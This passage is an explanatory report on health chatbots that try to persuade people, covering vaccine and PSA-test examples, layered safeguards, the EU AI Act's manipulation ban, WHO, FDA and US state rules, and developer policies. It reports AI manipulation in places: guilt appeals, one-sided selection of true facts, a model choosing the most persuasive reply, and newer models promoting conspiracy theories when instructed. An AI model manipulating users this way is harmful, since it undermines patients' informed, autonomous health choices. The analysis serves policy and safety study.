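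When Szabó and colleagues accounted for differences between people and topics in another analysis, Forty's benefit over no preparation was only 0.32 points and could easily have been due to chance. The estimated benefit of reading was slightly larger, at 0.45 points. A health service therefore has no good reason yet to replace an accurate leaflet with Forty.

The misleading essays also used the misconceptions that people had just practised refuting, so the experiment doesn't show whether Forty helps people with a new rumour a month later. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, found that conversations with AI made people believe misinformation less but gave them no lasting skill at recognising it. One of Forty's users also reported losing a little confidence in a true belief. A vaccine version would carry this risk because it would have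 to show parents rumours that some of them had never heard.

### One question through a combined chatbot

An invented example shows how these safeguards would work together. A mother writes that her daughter passed out after her last injection, and asks whether the HPV vaccine is safe for the girl. She doesn't mention that her daughter also had a rash and trouble breathing, which could be signs of a severe allergic reaction. The chatbot uses approved cards, but an LLM rewrites them to fit the question.

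| Step | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the message for emergencies | A girl who can't breathe properly now | Breathing trouble last time, because the mother left it out |
| Find an approved card about fainting | Invented facts about fainting | The possibility that the girl didn't simply faint |
| Check each claim in the LLM's version | A false claim that nobody faints twice | A missing warning about allergies |
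| Screen for manipulative tactics | "A good mother wouldn't wait" | A one-sided choice of true facts |
| Require benefits and risks | A reply that leaves out side effects | Which risk matters most for this girl |
| Ask about rash, swelling and breathing | The likely allergic reaction | Symptoms the mother never saw or has forgotten |
| Link to the source | A mistake, if the mother opens the link | A mistake, if she doesn't |
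| Refer her to a nurse before the injection | Details that need a proper medical history | A problem the mother doesn't raise and the nurse doesn't ask about |
| Have a clinician review a sample of conversations | A fault that affects many parents | Harm that has already happened |

If the chatbot doesn't ask about other symptoms, the mother might read that fainting is common among teenagers after an injection and that her daughter should sit or lie down for 15 minutes afterwards. This is true and comes from an approved card, so it would pass the fact-check. The advice could still be dangerous, because a nurse needs to know about a possible severe allergic reaction before giving another vaccine. The chatbot should ask about other symptoms before it chooses a card.

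Adding more safeguards could also cause problems. If the reply contains a list of risks, a statement of uncertainty, two links and a referral, the mother may skip most of it. She may also question the answer less if she knows that experts approved the cards. A developer could test for both problems by planting known faults, such as a missing question about allergies, and randomly removing one safeguard at a time. The test should measure whether parents tell the nurse about the earlier reaction, because a correct reply is of little use if they don't act on it.

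## Ethical standards and law for persuasion by health chatbots

A chatbot could pass every check described above and still be used to try to change a parent's mind. Some people think a health service should be allowed to do this as long as it is honest, while others think private conversations with a machine need stricter limits than leaflets do. The main AI rules in the EU and the United States cover serious harm, chatbots that pose as a person or a licensed clinician, and medical devices, so a chatbot that gives only true reasons, all for one choice, is usually legal.

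### The argument for open persuasion

A paediatrician who thinks a child should have the measles vaccine normally recommends it. Supporters of health persuasion argue that a chatbot may do the same if it discloses its aim and its claims are true. Their best argument is that if the chatbot said nothing, other people would still try to persuade parents, including some who spread false rumours. A clinic that says nothing to a mother who wrongly believes the vaccine causes autism does not make her choice any freer.

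The principle of informed consent partly supports this view. To consent to a treatment, a patient has to understand the options and their risks, so correcting a false belief makes the choice more her own. But the same principle requires clinicians to mention risks that might put her off the treatment. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider significant. A chatbot that corrects myths about a vaccine but never mentions its side effects therefore only partly follows the principle.

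Supporters can also point out that health services already use nudges. Thaler and Sunstein, who popularised the idea in *Nudge* (2008), define a nudge as a change in how a choice is presented that steers people without forbidding any option or much changing its cost. For example, a health service might send parents a letter with a vaccination appointment already booked for their child. Nudges are supposed to be easy to refuse, and parents can throw the letter away. A chatbot that answers each refusal with a new argument makes refusing more tiring, so the usual defence of nudging doesn't apply to it.

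### The argument for a stricter standard

If a health agency exaggerates in a leaflet, a journalist or another expert can notice and object, but a conversation with a chatbot is private. The chatbot also adapts to each worry and never gets tired, so the person always has to end the discussion. Critics therefore think disclosing the chatbot's aim isn't enough. A parent may read at the start that the chatbot supports vaccination, but twenty messages later she still can't tell which facts it has left out.

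A talk with a doctor is just as private and adaptive as one with a chatbot, but doctors can lose their licence, keep notes that others can inspect and usually have only a few minutes. A health service could copy some of these limits by keeping chatbot conversations for review, making a named clinician responsible for them and capping how often the chatbot raises the same subject.

A stronger reply is that chatbots haven't proved especially persuasive about health. In the HPV trials, they did no better on average than official web pages or a brochure, so a strict standard might guard against a power they don't have. This weakens the case for keeping chatbots neutral, but there is still reason to check them more closely than leaflets, because two messages can have the same average effect even if one puts heavy pressure on a few people. Newer models may also be more persuasive.

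A strict standard also has drawbacks. If a chatbot has to stay neutral about the measles vaccine, some parents it could have persuaded may leave their children unvaccinated, and those children may catch measles and infect babies too young to be vaccinated. Critics have to weigh these infections against the benefit of not trying to persuade parents.

### A measles vaccine and a prostate test

The dispute is easier to settle for the measles vaccine than for many other health decisions. The evidence is strong, the benefits far outweigh the risks for nearly all children, and vaccination also protects other people. Many parents are worried about safety, which facts can address, though a few refuse for religious or other reasons that facts can't answer. It seems reasonable for a chatbot to recommend this vaccine openly if it mentions the side effects, asks about medical reasons not to vaccinate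 and accepts a refusal.

Screening for prostate cancer with the PSA blood test involves a trade-off. In 2018 the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel, estimated that when 1,000 men aged 55 to 69 are offered the test over about 13 years, roughly one avoids dying of prostate cancer. About 50 have lasting erectile problems after treatment and 15 have urinary incontinence, and some of the treated cancers would never have caused trouble. Two well-informed men could reasonably choose differently, depending on whether they fear the cancer or these complications more.

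For decisions like this, many clinicians favour shared decision-making. In a widely used version that Elwyn and colleagues described in 2012, the clinician explains that there is a choice, describes the options and then helps the patient work out what matters to him. A chatbot that tries to get every man tested skips the last step, even if all its facts are correct. It would be fair, though, for a chatbot to persuade men to think about the decision before they see a doctor.

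The same kind of message can be fair in one case and manipulative in another. Akbulut and colleagues draw on the philosopher Robert Noggle, who holds that manipulation induces a "faulty mental state", such as a fear out of proportion to the danger. A true story about a child with severe measles might raise a parent's fear to a reasonable level, but one about a man who died of prostate cancer could easily make the screening test seem far more useful than it is, since it saves about one man in 1,000.

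Another problem arises if manipulation is hidden influence, as Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argued in 2019. A chatbot can be open about its aim but hide how it chooses its arguments. In one of Hackenburg's political experiments, a second model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. If a vaccine chatbot did this and learned that guilt works on anxious mothers, its influence would be partly hidden, even if every mother knew it was designed to promote vaccination.

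A clinician normally asks for consent before an injection or a PSA test, and can then correct a one-sided conversation the patient had with a chatbot. But this protects only people whom the chatbot persuaded to come. If an insurer's chatbot used selected true facts to talk people out of an expensive scan, they might never meet the clinician who could have told them the facts it left out.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

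Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans some uses of AI outright, including harmful manipulation. The ban binds both the company that provides a system and the organisation that uses it, so a health agency can't leave compliance to its supplier. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

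1. Someone places the AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The result is a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

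Under the EU AI Act, manipulation does not have to be intentional, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out. The European Commission's example is a system that learns manipulative techniques from its training data. A provider has a better defence if the behaviour was incidental and the provider had taken sensible precautions.

The condition about harm excludes many health chatbots from the ban. The Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques, which people can't consciously perceive, to get them to stop smoking. It considers this chatbot unlikely to cause significant harm, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. But the ban would cover a well-being chatbot that exploits people's vulnerabilities and leads some of them to exercise without rest or water, if this was reasonably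 likely to cause a heart attack or similar harm.

The smoking example shows how far the law differs from the ethical arguments. A chatbot that influences people without their awareness would fail Susser's test even if it improved their health, but under Article 5 a good result can be enough to make it legal. Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They also measured smaller harms, partly because minor harms to individuals could add up to a large harm across a society.

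### Would a truthful but one-sided chatbot break the EU ban?

A chatbot that selects facts to persuade parents to accept the measles vaccine would almost certainly not be prohibited, because the usual result is that the child is vaccinated and has a sore arm, which is far below the threshold for significant harm. The selection of facts might still count as deceptive, because the European Commission includes misleading as well as false information, and cites a ruling under consumer law that accurate information can mislead. It might also impair an informed decision, which in the Commission's view requires understanding the options, risks and benefits. The conclusion could be different if the chatbot also urged vaccination on parents whose children had a known severe allergy to the vaccine.

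A chatbot that presented only the case for PSA testing would come closer to breaking the law. The Commission considers that long-lasting or irreversible harm typically meets the threshold, and incontinence after surgery can be permanent. A regulator would still have to show that the chatbot used manipulative or deceptive techniques, that these led men to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that serious harm was reasonably likely. The likelihood of serious harm is uncertain because most men who take the test are not harmed in this way.

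The guidelines also describe lawful persuasion, which the ban doesn't cover. A system that persuades lawfully is open about its aims, gives relevant and accurate information, and helps people evaluate that information. A chatbot that hides its aim or leaves out the main risks doesn't fit this description, but that alone doesn't make it illegal, because the ban applies only when all four conditions are met.

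Health chatbots get less leeway for accidental errors than some other systems. The European Commission accepts that a model which makes things up by accident may not be deceptive, particularly if the provider has warned users and added safeguards. But it limits this leniency to systems that aren't intended for or used in sensitive settings where serious harm is likely, such as health. The Commission's *Recital 29*, which officially explains the ban, adds that the ban should not affect lawful medical treatment that meets medical standards, for example with the patient's explicit consent.

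Breaking the ban can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 5 has applied since February 2025, but according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the rules for enforcing it took effect only on 2 August 2026, so there has been little time for cases to clarify what the ban covers. The examples regulators give are extreme. For instance, the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Prohibited practices* lists chatbots that promote self-harm.

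### Other EU rules

The AI Act also lists "high-risk" uses, which are legal but must meet strict requirements. One EU country asked whether self-help therapy chatbots should be on the list. The European Commission answered in May 2026 that most fall outside the current list and that it would gather more evidence before changing it. Chatbots that qualify as medical devices must already meet separate rules, and the most harmful chatbots may fall under Article 5. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended Article 5 in July, but the new bans cover sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, not health advice.

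Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to design chatbots so that users know they are dealing with AI, as SCL's *European Commission publishes guidelines on AI transparency obligations* (2026) explains. This rule doesn't require a chatbot to tell users that its operator has instructed it to persuade them.

Consumer law may be a bigger obstacle for a company with something to sell. EU law on unfair commercial practices does not require significant harm, and it covers true information presented in a misleading way. A supplement seller's chatbot that listed only the benefits of its sleeping tablets could break this law even if the tablets hurt nobody. The law applies to businesses dealing with consumers, so it is less likely to cover a public agency that offers free vaccinations.

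Companies that build the most powerful models have further duties. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four "systemic" risks of general-purpose AI (GPAI), alongside cyberattacks, loss of control, and biological and other weapons. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic use of persuasion, deception or messages tailored to individuals to distort what people believe or do, when the targets are whole populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect are particular concerns. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says developers must always assess these four risks and reduce any that are unacceptable.

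The code is voluntary, and the European Commission presents it as one way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that don't sign must still meet the Act's requirements. Because the code mentions persuasion as well as deception, a truthful campaign aimed at millions of parents could still fall under it, but someone would have to show that the campaign distorted the parents' beliefs or behaviour. The code's duties also fall on the company that made the model, not on the health agency that wrote the prompt.

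### World Health Organization guidance

In 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) published non-binding guidance on large multimodal models, which can handle images or sound as well as text. A copy of WHO's web page *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence for Health* saved in May 2026 still listed it. In the guidance, WHO warns that chatbots may become more persuasive and addictive, and could persuade people to act against their interests or well-being. It also describes a grey area between clinical products, which regulators check closely, and wellness products, which they check much less, although people may get medical advice from either.

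The UN Innovation Network's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* summarises WHO's advice that governments should use laws and policies to hold models used in health care to ethical and human rights standards, including respect for autonomy, whatever the level of risk. A truthful but one-sided chatbot could fail to respect autonomy without causing physical harm. WHO's approach is therefore closer to the critics' position than Article 5 is, but a patient can't enforce it unless their government makes it law.

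### US rules for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, with several exceptions. A 2016 law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, such as an app that reminds people to exercise. It also excludes some software that helps clinicians make decisions, if they can check the reasons for its recommendations, but this exception doesn't cover software for patients. The FDA revised its guidance on both kinds of software in January 2026.

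Vaccination and cancer screening are about disease, so a chatbot that promotes them isn't simply a wellness product, but it may still avoid most device rules. The FDA's 2022 policy on device software lists types of software for which the agency does not intend to enforce those rules, because the risk to patients is low. One type uses details such as a person's age, sex and behaviour to recommend screening or prevention, based on advice from established authorities. A chatbot that followed official screening advice could plausibly fit this type, even if it presented only the reasons for screening.

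A chatbot that judged whether a patient's symptoms were an emergency would be harder to exempt from medical device rules. The maker's claims matter a great deal, which is probably one reason companies tell people not to use general chatbots for diagnosis. Device rules mainly cover whether a product is safe and does what its maker claims. They don't set a general standard for how hard a chatbot may push a patient towards one choice.

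### US state laws

State legislatures have dealt more directly with how chatbots present themselves. These five laws show the range.

| Law and date it took effect | Who must comply | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030, January 2025 | Hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices | Label AI-written messages about a patient's health and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed clinician has reviewed the message |
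| California AB 489, January 2026 | Companies that develop or deploy AI | Do not imply that a licensed human clinician is giving the advice |
| Utah HB 452, May 2025 | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | Disclose that the chatbot is AI, and do not use what people type to target most advertising at them |
| Nevada AB 406, July 2025 | AI providers | Do not claim that an AI system can provide professional mental health care |
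| Illinois HB 1806, August 2025 | Anyone offering therapy in the state | Do not provide therapy through AI alone; licensed therapists may use it for limited support |

None of these laws stops a clearly labelled chatbot from giving only true reasons to have a vaccine or a PSA test. A chatbot's name or persona could cause more legal trouble than its arguments. In the Chinese school trial, parents could choose a warm "nurse" version of the chatbot. In California, a similar label might break AB 489 if it implied that a real nurse was answering.

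Utah's limit on advertising comes closest to addressing the critics' main worry. It deals with the risk that a company could use what a person confides to a chatbot to sell to them. But the law covers only mental health chatbots, so it wouldn't protect someone who told a general health chatbot about their fear of cancer.

The Illinois law could affect a vaccine chatbot only if the chatbot provided therapy. Motivational interviewing is also used in addiction counselling, so a chatbot that used it to help people stop drinking might come closer to the legal limit than one that used it to discuss a stool test.

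### What developers promise

Some AI companies' own rules about one-sided information are stricter than the law. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, stated in 2025 that the assistant must not steer users to pursue its own agenda, and it counted selective emphasis and concealing relevant facts as forms of steering. This clearly applies if ChatGPT develops an agenda by itself, but it is less clear whether it applies when a health agency openly gives the model the job of promoting vaccination.

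Anthropic published a similar document, a constitution for its Claude models, in January 2026. It allows Claude to appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and tells it not to create a false impression through selective emphasis. A business that builds a product on Claude can restrict what Claude discusses but can't turn it against users, for example by having it create false urgency. Claude could probably state a true but frightening fact about measles, but it could not leave out the harms of PSA testing if the omission made a man think the test had none.

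Usage policies bind the customer and are usually less specific about persuasion. OpenAI's October 2025 policy bars people from using its services to manipulate or deceive others. It also bars tailored medical advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Google's generative AI policy bars misleading claims about harmful health practices when they are meant to deceive. A health agency that made selective but true arguments for a vaccine would probably not break Google's rule, but it might break OpenAI's, depending on how the company interpreted "manipulate".

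Companies also disagree about whether persuasion belongs among the gravest risks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework and left it to the *Model Spec* and usage policies. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. DeepMind's threshold for concern is a model that could systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and cause severe harm at scale, so a chatbot that pressured a few thousand parents would fall far below it.

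Google reported the manipulation tests in its release documents for Gemini 3 Pro. The later paper by Akbulut and colleagues also reported how often the model used manipulative cues and gave fuller results by subject and country.

A developer's written policy also doesn't guarantee that its model will follow it. Most of the newer models in Costello's conspiracy experiments promoted a conspiracy theory when told to. A health agency that relies on such a policy should therefore test the model with the agency's own prompt and check how it responds when a patient says no.
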